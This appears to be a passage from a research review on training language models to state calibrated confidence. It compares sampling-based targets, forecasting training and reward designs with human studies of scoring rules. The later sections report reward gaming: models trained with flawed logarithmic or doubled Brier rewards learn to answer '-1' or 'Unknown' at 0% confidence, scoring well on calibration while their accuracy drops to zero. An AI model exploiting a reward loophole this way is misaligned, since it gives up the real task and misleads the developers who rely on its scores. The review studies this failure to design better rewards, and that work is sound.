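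GPT-3 did almost as well without fine-tuning when its prompt contained 50 of the examples. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model already had information about which answers were likely to be right, and that the examples showed it how to use that information. Koriat and colleagues give a similar explanation for why one summary can be enough for people.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, did not calculate percentages at all. They gave a model a question and its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and trained it to predict "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to "yes" is its confidence. This is outcome feedback, which did little for the people who judged Sieck and Arkes's 120 jurors. It works here because training does the pooling. Suppose the model cannot tell 100 answers apart and 70 of them are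 right. If it gives "yes" a probability of $p$ each time, the average penalty in training is

$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$. Each graded answer pushes $p$ slightly up or down, and the pushes balance at 70%.

Kapoor and colleagues tried training sets of 200 to 20,000 graded answers. About 1,000 were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the untrained model whether its answer was right, and the gains became smaller after about 5,000. Adding a penalty for moving the model's predictions too far from the original ones lowered ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, averaged over six models. The team also set aside 2,000 graded answers for a final rescaling of the probabilities. The method produces a separate judge that has to run after the model has answered, and does not teach the model to write a percentage along with its answer.

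### Targets from ten answers to the same question

Steyvers and colleagues pooled questions on which the model's answers were equally consistent. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the model each training question ten times, with some randomness in its output.
2. Find the most common answer and count how many of the ten match it. (For trivia questions, a second model first groups answers that mean the same thing.)
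3. Check the most common answer against the answer key.
4. Take all the questions with the same level of agreement and calculate how often the most common answer was right.
5. Write a training example that gives the most common answer and states that share as the confidence, after adding a random amount of up to five percentage points in either direction.

The confidence target for a question is $\hat c=a(s)+\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the agreement on the question, $a(s)$ is the share of right answers at that level of agreement, and $\varepsilon$ is a random amount.

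Here is an example with invented numbers. The question is when the Suez Canal opened. The model answers 1869 seven times, 1859 twice and 1871 once, so its agreement is 7 out of 10. The researcher then looks up that level in a table built from all the questions:

| Matching answers (invented) | Questions | Most common answer right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| 7 of 10 | 160 | 72 | 45% |
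| 10 of 10 | 240 | 180 | 75% |

The share is 45%. If the random amount is +2 points, the training example gives 1869 as the answer and 0.47 as the confidence score. The answer is right, but that has almost no effect on the target because this question is only one of the 160 in its row. If the model had given the wrong answer 1859 seven times, the example would have used 1859 as the answer, again with a confidence of about 45%.

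Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on 2,000 questions from MMLU-PRO (college-level multiple choice), 2,000 from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) or 800 from TriviaQA (short trivia answers), going through each set ten times. Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute but is only necessary before training. The trained model states its confidence in a single run.

### Results with and without the accuracy lookup

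To find out what the fourth step contributed, Steyvers and colleagues also trained versions of the model to state the raw agreement, which would be about 70% in the Suez example. The table compares both versions with the untrained model on new questions from the subject used in training.

| | MMLU-PRO | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before training | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| ECE, trained on raw agreement | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
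| ECE, trained with the accuracy lookup | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| AUROC before training | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, trained on raw agreement | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, trained with the accuracy lookup | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The full method produced good calibration on all three sets and also improved discrimination (AUROC). Accuracy barely changed (it stayed at 21% on GSM8K), as expected, because the examples contain the model's own most common answers, including the wrong ones. Better answers therefore can't explain the improvement in AUROC.

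Removing the lookup made ECE worse by 0.27 on average and left discrimination the same, within the margin of error. So the agreement scores account for the whole gain in discrimination and a little over half of the gain in calibration, and the lookup accounts for the rest of the gain in calibration. Adding random amounts to the targets made no measurable difference to calibration or discrimination, but it did lead the model to use more distinct confidence values (81 rather than 12 on TriviaQA).

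The figures before training look worse than they would in ordinary use. Because full agreement was so common, Steyvers and colleagues discarded many of the questions that had it, mostly easier ones, from both the training and test sets. The most common answer was right 46% of the time on the full GSM8K set, but only 23% of the time on the test questions. (Even 46% is low for this model, probably because the answer format left no room for written working.) The untrained model's average stated confidence on the GSM8K test must have been about 96%, so its ECE on the full set would have been nearer 0.5 than 0.75, which is still very poor calibration.

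The other trained model, Llama 3.1 70B, improved in much the same way on MMLU-PRO and GSM8K. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.11, but its AUROC rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. Both models gained less on subjects outside the training set.

### Is the lookup a form of performance feedback?

The lookup gives the share of answers that turn out right at each level of agreement, just as a calibration graph does for each level of a person's feeling of confidence. Without the lookup, the model could still rank its answers but put the wrong numbers on them, which supports the analogy because Koriat and colleagues thought the same was true of untrained people.

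The analogy fails in one important respect, because a calibration graph groups answers by the person's stated confidence, whereas the lookup ignores the model's. Grouping by stated confidence would have been almost useless for GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, and nearly every target would have been close to 21%. The trained model would have had a low ECE but almost no discrimination, like the respondent in the earlier example who was 55% confident in everything. The researchers had to use repeated sampling instead, which has no counterpart in the human experiments. Training then had to teach the model to predict, from a single reading of a question, how well ten answers would agree, whereas people who learn from a graph only have to correct the number they state.

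The model's feedback is also more specific than the feedback people get, and harder to ignore. People receive a summary of their performance, which they have to apply themselves and may dismiss. The model is trained ten times on a confidence target for each of 2,000 questions, and every repetition changes its parameters.

The larger sample also reduces chance error. In a summary of 200 answers, the chance error at each level of confidence is about 8 points. If 2,000 questions are spread evenly over ten levels of agreement, each level has 200 questions and a chance error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to correct each level separately, so developers who copy the human training should use a larger sample.

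### Questions with no answer key

A developer can measure agreement without knowing the right answer, and so could train a model to state its raw agreement even on questions whose answers nobody can check. Judging by the results above, this would improve discrimination as much as the full method does, but leave the model badly overconfident.

The developer would take a risk by borrowing the lookup from a subject that has an answer key, because the same level of agreement corresponds to different accuracy in different subjects. On the full question sets, raw agreement had an ECE of 0.29 on MMLU-PRO and 0.08 on TriviaQA. A correction learned on MMLU-PRO would make the model much too doubtful about trivia. A fixed correction for people has the same problem when the difficulty of the questions changes. No correction can identify the questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer ten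 times.

Kapoor and colleagues tested their trained models on questions that have no answer, and the models gave lower probabilities of being correct than models without this training did. The training used only ordinary graded answers, so models do not seem to need examples of unanswerable questions to learn to give lower probabilities on them.

### Forecasts that resolve later

Forecasts do have checkable answers, but the answers may take months to arrive. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) say in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that waiting for events is too slow for training. The alternative is to use events that have already happened, but after the model's training data ended, so they are still in the future for the model.

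Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with news articles in *Future-as-Label*. They chose a cutoff date and used only articles from before it to generate a yes-or-no question about what would happen afterward. The model being trained was given the earlier articles and produced a probability. A separate model with access to later articles had already determined the outcome, so the probability could be scored at once. The length of the wait for an outcome makes no difference to this kind of training, whereas its effect on people is unknown.

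The model was trained with reinforcement learning. It made four forecasts for each question, and training made those that scored better than the group's average more likely. Suppose the forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the event happened, training favours 60% and especially 80%, even if 40% was the sensible forecast. As with graded answers, a single outcome can push the model in the wrong direction, and the model becomes calibrated only because these errors cancel over thousands of questions.

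Two related studies used the same general approach. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a version of DeepSeek-R1 on generated questions and on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with several scoring rules.

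| Model trained | Training questions | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 500 generated from news | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 | 965 generated from news | 0.110 | 0.043 |

The first result averages seven forecasts per question; another training variant reached 0.054. The last result is for a logarithmic score; a Brier reward gave 0.057. Market prices on the Polymarket questions had an ECE of 0.043. Lightning Rod Labs, which makes the software that generated many of the questions, led all three studies, but others report similar gains. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions had the lowest calibration error of all the models compared,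 including several from leading companies. The study's training runs typically cut ECE by 30–40%. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning especially improved calibration, and worked better than adjusting the model's probabilities afterwards.

Some of this improvement may come from learning the base rate. In the GPT-OSS-120B study, 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one. Answering 27% to every test question would have produced an ECE of about 0.015, better than any of the trained models. But it would have produced a Brier score of 0.204, compared with 0.165 to 0.173 for the trained models, so they had learned or kept much more than the base rate. The untrained model already had a Brier score of 0.186, though, and training raised its AUROC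 only from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751, so training mostly changed calibration. A model that has partly learned how often generated questions resolve to "yes" may do worse on questions from elsewhere. The Metaculus result is reassuring on this point because people wrote those questions.

Outcome training can also make overconfidence worse. With one standard training algorithm, 39% of the DeepSeek model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. The algorithm rescales the scores on each question so that their spread is always the same. Without this rescaling, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme. Being slightly too sure normally raises the score a little on most questions and lowers it a lot on a few, and the rescaling shrinks those large losses. Einhorn and Hogarth explain human overconfidence in a similar way, with successes counting for too much and failures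 for too little.

When questions are about past events, the answers can also leak into training. Chandak and colleagues generated questions from about 248,000 news articles and found that over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training without removing these leaks made the model worse. Filtering left about 52,000 questions, and training on them improved calibration on later events. The reward combined correctness with the Brier score, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). A model may also have seen the outcomes in pretraining, so *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends testing on questions that were still unresolved during training. Repeating questions in training may also be a risk. The 2025 DeepSeek study used each question once, in date order, because repeated passes led the model to memorise the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues went through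 their questions five times and still saw improvement, perhaps because names are harder to memorise as answers than yes or no.

Developers could also train on market prices, which are available before an event resolves. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar gives a target of about 30%, much like the figure from Steyvers and colleagues' lookup, with less chance error than a single outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trained small models to match Polymarket prices, using summaries of the news. The models' forecasts moved closer to the prices but stopped improving at about the same point regardless of model size, apparently because the summaries left out too much or were wrong. Prices may still be worth copying, because all 12 language models tested in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecast less accurately than the market,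 even with tools for searching dated news. But a model trained only to match prices would also learn the market's mistakes.

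## Scoring rules as teaching tools and as training rewards

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting models with scores instead of target percentages. Teachers and experimenters can also use scores with people, as feedback or as the basis for pay. The formula matters in both cases, because some reasonable-looking formulas give the best average score to people who exaggerate their confidence.

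A scoring rule can reward you for claiming more certainty than you have. Suppose your penalty is the distance between your stated probability and the outcome, and you believe an event is 70% likely. If you say 70%, your penalty is 0.3 when the event happens and 0.7 when it doesn't, which averages 0.42. If you say 100%, your penalty is 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, which averages 0.30.

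### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score doesn't have this problem because it is proper, so honest reports get the best expected score. The proof takes one line. Let $p$ be the probability you believe and $q$ the one you report. Your expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on your report, and $(q-p)^2$ is smallest when $q=p$. Reporting a probability 10 percentage points away from $p$ adds 0.01 to the average penalty, and reporting one 30 points away adds 0.09.

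The main alternative is the logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what actually happened. The expected penalty is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope, $-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=p$, so this rule is proper as well. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
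|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, someone who is wrong at 99.9% confidence loses hardly more than someone who is wrong at 99%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, so a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average penalty infinite. Anyone who pays people by this rule therefore has to cap the penalty.

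### Scores and pay for people

Glenn Brier published his score in 1950 as a way of checking weather forecasts. Its effect on people is hard to isolate in weather services, decision-analysis courses and forecasting tournaments. The Dutch forecasters whom Murphy and Daan studied had another year of experience by the time they improved, and a course or tournament that scores everyone has no unscored group for comparison. Experiments that vary participants' pay are more informative, but their results are mixed.

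In *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, Fischer (1982) had people predict the first-year grades of 40 college students from their sex, test scores and school grades. Some participants earned money according to a capped logarithmic score. They gave far fewer very high or very low probabilities and scored much better on that rule, but their forecasts were no closer to those of a statistical model that used the same facts. People seem to have learned from the pay to avoid the reports that could lose them the most money, without getting better at judging the students. Telling people each outcome had no effect.

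Other experiments are more favourable to proper rules. Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, tested whether people report strategically under an improper rule. They used only participants who had first shown that they were risk-neutral, so that risk aversion could not explain the results. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, cite this among several studies in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, along with others in which paying for accuracy worked better than not paying. But according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, when Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several proper payment schemes with simply asking people online for their beliefs, the schemes did not always give better data.

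These experiments mostly test whether pay makes people report what they already believe. One way to test whether it teaches them anything is to stop paying and see whether the improvement lasts. Niu and Harvey (2022) ran this kind of check on feedback in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*. People who learned the actual inflation rate after each forecast became less overconfident and stayed that way after the feedback stopped. Niu and Harvey conclude that the feedback taught people something and didn't just make them try harder for a while.

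### Risk, and whether people understand the rule

The proof that a rule is proper assumes that people want the highest average score. Many people will accept lower average pay for a safer payment, and under the Brier score the safest report is 50%, which pays the same whatever happens. Someone who is 80% sure may therefore report 70%. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) avoids this problem by rewarding people with a chance to win a fixed prize. The person wins if the squared error of the report is smaller than a random number. A better score therefore only raises the chance of winning, so someone who wants to win has no reason to shift their report toward 50%.

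Danz and colleagues tested how this works in practice by telling students the chance that a hidden urn was red, such as eight in ten, and then asking how likely it was to be red. The correct answer was the number the students had just read. The prize was $8. The first three columns below show part of what participants could learn about the payment, and the last gives the overall chance of winning when the urn has an 80% chance of being red.

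| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents. It also raises the chance of winning when the urn is blue from 36% to 51%, which looks attractive to someone who doesn't work out the average.

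People who saw these figures reported less truthfully than people who didn't. In *Belief Elicitation* (2020), an earlier report on the research, Danz and colleagues found an error rate above 40% with full information, and only 15% of participants always told the truth. The false reports leaned toward 50%. When the experimenters withheld the figures, participants made far fewer false reports, and those no longer leaned toward 50%. Another group started without the figures and gradually learned them from feedback on their earnings. These participants were as truthful as the uninformed group at first, but by the end they were as untruthful as the informed one. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the lean toward the centre.

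The students had no trouble with the question itself, so the figures must have misled them. A calculator that combined the two chances removed the bias, though false reports remained common. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about the urn and only asked people to pick a pair of chances from the list, most still didn't pick the best pair.

This is a problem for anyone who uses such pay to measure calibration, because a pull toward 50% lowers overconfident people's stated confidence and can make them look better calibrated than they are. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the payment figures, but the difference disappeared when they saw them.

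People mostly don't seem to learn from a scoring rule's formula. Summaries of their results have helped them, such as the calibration graph that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used. A Brier score alone is hard to learn from because it mixes knowledge with calibration. When Benson and Önkal gave forecasters separate feedback on parts of the score, the forecasters switched from two-digit probabilities to one-digit ones, which people given only outcomes did not do. A teacher would do well to use a proper rule, tell people that honest answers give them the best expected score, and show them a calibration graph instead of the payoff table.

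Prizes for rank can cause a different distortion, even when the scoring rule is proper. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event is 70% likely, and the one with the best Brier score wins $100. If all ten report 70%, they tie and each can expect $10. If one reports 100% while the others still report 70%, that forecaster wins the whole prize 70% of the time. Exaggerating is riskier in a contest with many questions, because it worsens a forecaster's score on average. But the prize goes to the best score, and in a large field some exaggerators will be lucky. A tournament organiser who wants honest probabilities should pay forecasters based on their scores rather than their ranks.

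### A reward for being right and for knowing it

The right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) ignores stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from that reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model writes after its answer, the reward is

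$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer at 60% confidence earns 0.84 and a wrong one at 60% loses 0.36. A wrong answer at 0% earns exactly zero. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

This simplified form shows both parts of the theorem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. First, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 earn an expected 0.36, 0.27 and 0.20. Second, when confidence is honest, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn an expected 0.36, while one with a 30% chance would earn 0.09.

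*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to see why such a reward works. In an exam where a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering gains points on average only if your chance of being right is above $t$. Suppose you write down an answer and a confidence, and the examiner then draws $t$ at random and counts your answer only if your confidence is above $t$. If you overstate your confidence, the examiner will count some answers on which you lose points on average. If you understate it, the examiner will throw out some answers that would have gained you points on average. RLCR's reward equals the average result of this exam when the examiner draws low values of $t$ more often than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$. An honest answer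 never loses points on average at any value of $t$ where it counts, so a deliberately wrong answer can't do better.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the information it needed.

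| Training, tested on the same kind of question | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The RLVR model was right 63% of the time with an ECE of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been nearly 100% almost every time. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with one model instead of two. The accuracy difference is under one point, which chance could easily produce on a test of this size. In mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR, at nearly the same accuracy. The gain depends on the model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for RLVR.

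RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. The reward improves calibration much more than the analysis does. The RLCR model's ECE was only 0.09 even without the analysis, whereas adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR may have improved discrimination mainly by teaching the model to put information it already had into its stated percentage. The probabilities that the RLVR model gave to its answer tokens already had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than that of the RLCR model's stated confidence. The calibration gain was smaller on subjects outside the training set.

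### When a wrong answer pays better

If the Brier score can serve as a reward, the logarithmic score might seem to be an equally good choice. It is proper, so it does give the model a reason to state honest confidence. But it can also make wrong answers pay. With honest confidence, a reward of 1 for being right minus the logarithmic penalty has an expected value of

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, this is about −0.23, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0. Every other answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right also scores lower than the surely wrong one. Because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, no fixed bonus for being right can remove the problem entirely.

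*Beyond Binary Rewards* confirmed this with a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to guess the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. The model trained with the logarithmic version learned to answer −1 with 0% confidence on nearly every question. Its ECE and Brier score were perfect, but its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier version kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time, and had an ECE of 0.02.

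The researchers designed the toy task to elicit this failure, and they told the model in the prompt that it could answer −1. The failure did not occur when they used the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, both only slightly worse than with the Brier reward.

But Tan and colleagues did find the failure on ordinary questions, with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. They also tried doubling the Brier penalty's usual weight. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is then $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$, which is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with each reward.

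| Reward | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, easy | Same, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 95.4% |
| RLCR (Brier penalty) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 95.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Brier penalty, nothing for being right | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

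On HotpotQA, the model gave up most often on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, it sometimes wrote only "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it gave up completely under both flawed rewards, but on BigMath the doubled penalty did hardly any harm. Tan and colleagues did not establish exactly when the failure occurs, so a developer can't rely on a flawed reward just because it worked on one set of questions.

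The logarithmic penalty is still usable if the developer gives it a small enough weight and keeps stated confidence away from 0% and 100%. Psychometricians proposed a truncated logarithmic score of this kind for people in 1966. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, answers that are more likely to be right earn a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above about 0.5%. Tan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with this weight.

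### Separating the answer from the confidence

RLCR gives a single reward to the whole response, including the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the goals of accuracy and calibration interfere with each other. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident answers are still right more often than its less confident ones. Making right answers more likely then also raises the model's average confidence, even though calibration requires it to fall. The theorem behind RLCR still holds, because it covers only which response earns the most reward and not the steps that training takes to get there.

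Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), splits each response in two. The reward for being right affects only the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for calibration affects only those of the stated confidence. Stating low confidence in a wrong answer therefore no longer earns a calibration reward for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, including the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

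| | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 ECE | Average accuracy, five sets | Average ECE, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 40.0% | 0.515 | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's drop on AIME from 40.0% to 32.8% amounts to about two problems, because the competition has only 30. Averaged over all five sets, RLCR was less than one point below RLVR. The same RLVR model averaged 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for a number, so some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from calibration may come from asking for the number. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence for separation itself. When they removed it from their method and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

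*Beyond Binary Rewards* had tried something similar with less success. The researchers took a finished RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to its uncertainty analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, whereas applying the reward to the whole response had reduced it to zero. But ECE was 0.08 and AUROC only 0.53, both worse than with RLCR. The researchers suspect that a finished RLVR model is a poor starting point because its answers may have become less varied. DCPO trains both parts at once, which may be why it did better.

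DCPO has a theoretical flaw of its own. Its confidence target is a weighted average of the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were right. The penalty is the absolute difference between this target and the stated confidence, and Tan and colleagues point out that a penalty of this form is not proper. Suppose five of the eight attempts are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.81 for the right attempts and 0.31 for the wrong ones. If the model can't tell which attempts are right, its confidence should be 0.625, but it gets the smallest average penalty by saying 0.81 every time. With a squared penalty, 0.625 would be best. DCPO's measured calibration is still good, so the flaw may not matter much in practice, but it would be easy to correct.

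### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model could state its confidence before or after it works out an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that these are different quantities and need different targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve a question like this one, so the target is the share of its attempts that are right. After reasoning, it can take its solution into account, so the target is whether that solution is right. *CALIBER* has the model state both confidences and applies a squared penalty to each.

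The researchers compared this with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained and tested on the same mathematics problems. The figures for CALIBER use the confidence stated after reasoning.

| | 7B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | 30B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
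| Confidence before reasoning only | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.681 | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model. On the larger model, it was hardly better calibrated than RLCR and slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues also used the test questions to choose which stage of training to report for each method, so all of these figures are probably slightly too favorable. The version of the larger model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC close to 0.5, so it apparently gave much the same number every time.

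Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether matching them mattered. On the trained subject, the swap raised the larger model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 but slightly lowered the smaller model's, from 0.028 to 0.024. CALIBER's advantage for the smaller model on that subject may therefore come more from asking twice, or from the order of training, than from matching each number to its target.

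When Finlay and colleagues applied all the rewards from the start, the confidence stated before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. Training compares several attempts at the same question, and all of them have the same target for this initial confidence. If the model states nearly the same confidence each time, the rewards for it hardly differ, and the other rewards outweigh those small differences. The researchers therefore trained the initial confidence alone for the first 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

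### Rewards on the distribution of answers

All these methods train a number that the model writes down. *SanSi* (2026) instead trains the probabilities from which a model draws its answers when it chooses among listed options. With a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, the model does best by putting all its probability on a single option, so it becomes overconfident. *SanSi* subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to its choice. Suppose an option is right on 60% of similar questions. If the model gives it 90%, the average reward for choosing it is $0.6-0.9=-0.3$, and training makes that choice less likely. If the model gives it 40%, the average reward is 0.2, and training makes the choice more likely. On average, this moves the probabilities in the same direction as training on the Brier score would. In each of three training runs, the method had a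 lower ECE than ordinary supervised training (about 0.08 compared with 0.09 on average) and similar accuracy.

A model can word the same answer to an open-ended question in many ways. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with RLCR stated different confidences in responses that gave the same answer. They instead based the reward on whether answers agree in meaning. The model answers each question eight times, and another model judges which answers mean the same thing. The reward for a right answer is the share of the other seven that agree with it, and the reward for a wrong answer is the share that disagree with it. This should make right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do, so that agreement indicates that an answer is likely to be right.

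Suppose four of the eight answers to the Suez Canal question are 1869, which is right, three are 1859 and one is 1871. Each 1869 agrees with three of the other seven answers and earns 0.43. Each 1859 disagrees with five and earns 0.71. The single 1871 disagrees with all seven and earns 1. The reward is therefore highest for an unusual wrong answer, and when Yu and colleagues trained a model on this reward alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%.

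They therefore add the usual point for being right, and raise the weight on agreement from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The final weight looks slightly too high. If only one of the eight answers is right, it matches none of the others and earns 1 point, while a wrong answer that also matches none earns 1.2. This may partly explain why the method lost some accuracy. On HotpotQA questions with no supporting paragraphs, Llama 3.1 8B got 27.0% right after this training and 30.8% after RLVR.

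Calibration improved a lot in return. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers, grouped them by meaning and computed confidence from the spread. If all 16 mean the same thing, confidence is 100%, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 50%. On HotpotQA, Llama's ECE measured this way fell from 0.295 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.91. RLCR had an ECE of 0.176 and an AUROC of 0.69, but its confidence came from a single response, so the comparison is not quite fair. Showing users this kind of confidence also requires generating and judging the extra samples.

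### What changes when a model does the optimising

A person paid by the logarithmic version of the reward could also earn more by writing nonsense and claiming 0% confidence. But they would have to notice this first, and most of Danz and colleagues' participants couldn't find the best choice in a list. Many people would also feel foolish giving an answer they knew was wrong. A mistake in a scoring formula can therefore go unnoticed for years in a classroom.

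A model can learn to exploit a scoring rule without identifying the loophole. In RLCR's training, the model produced 32 responses to each question. If one of them is "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and it scores better than the honest attempts, training makes that response more likely. Over thousands of questions, even a small scoring advantage can make it the model's usual response. Doubling the Brier penalty to put more emphasis on calibration reduced one model's accuracy on DeepMath from 53% to zero.

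The same process avoids some problems that arise with people. A model in training is never shown the payoff table, so the table can't mislead it, and training does not favor a safe reward over a higher average one. Training also compares each response with others to the same question, but subtracting the group's average score does not change which report is best, as a prize for rank can. Rescaling each group's scores to the same spread does distort the incentive. The algorithm that made one forecasting model so overconfident includes that step, and RLCR's developers left it out.

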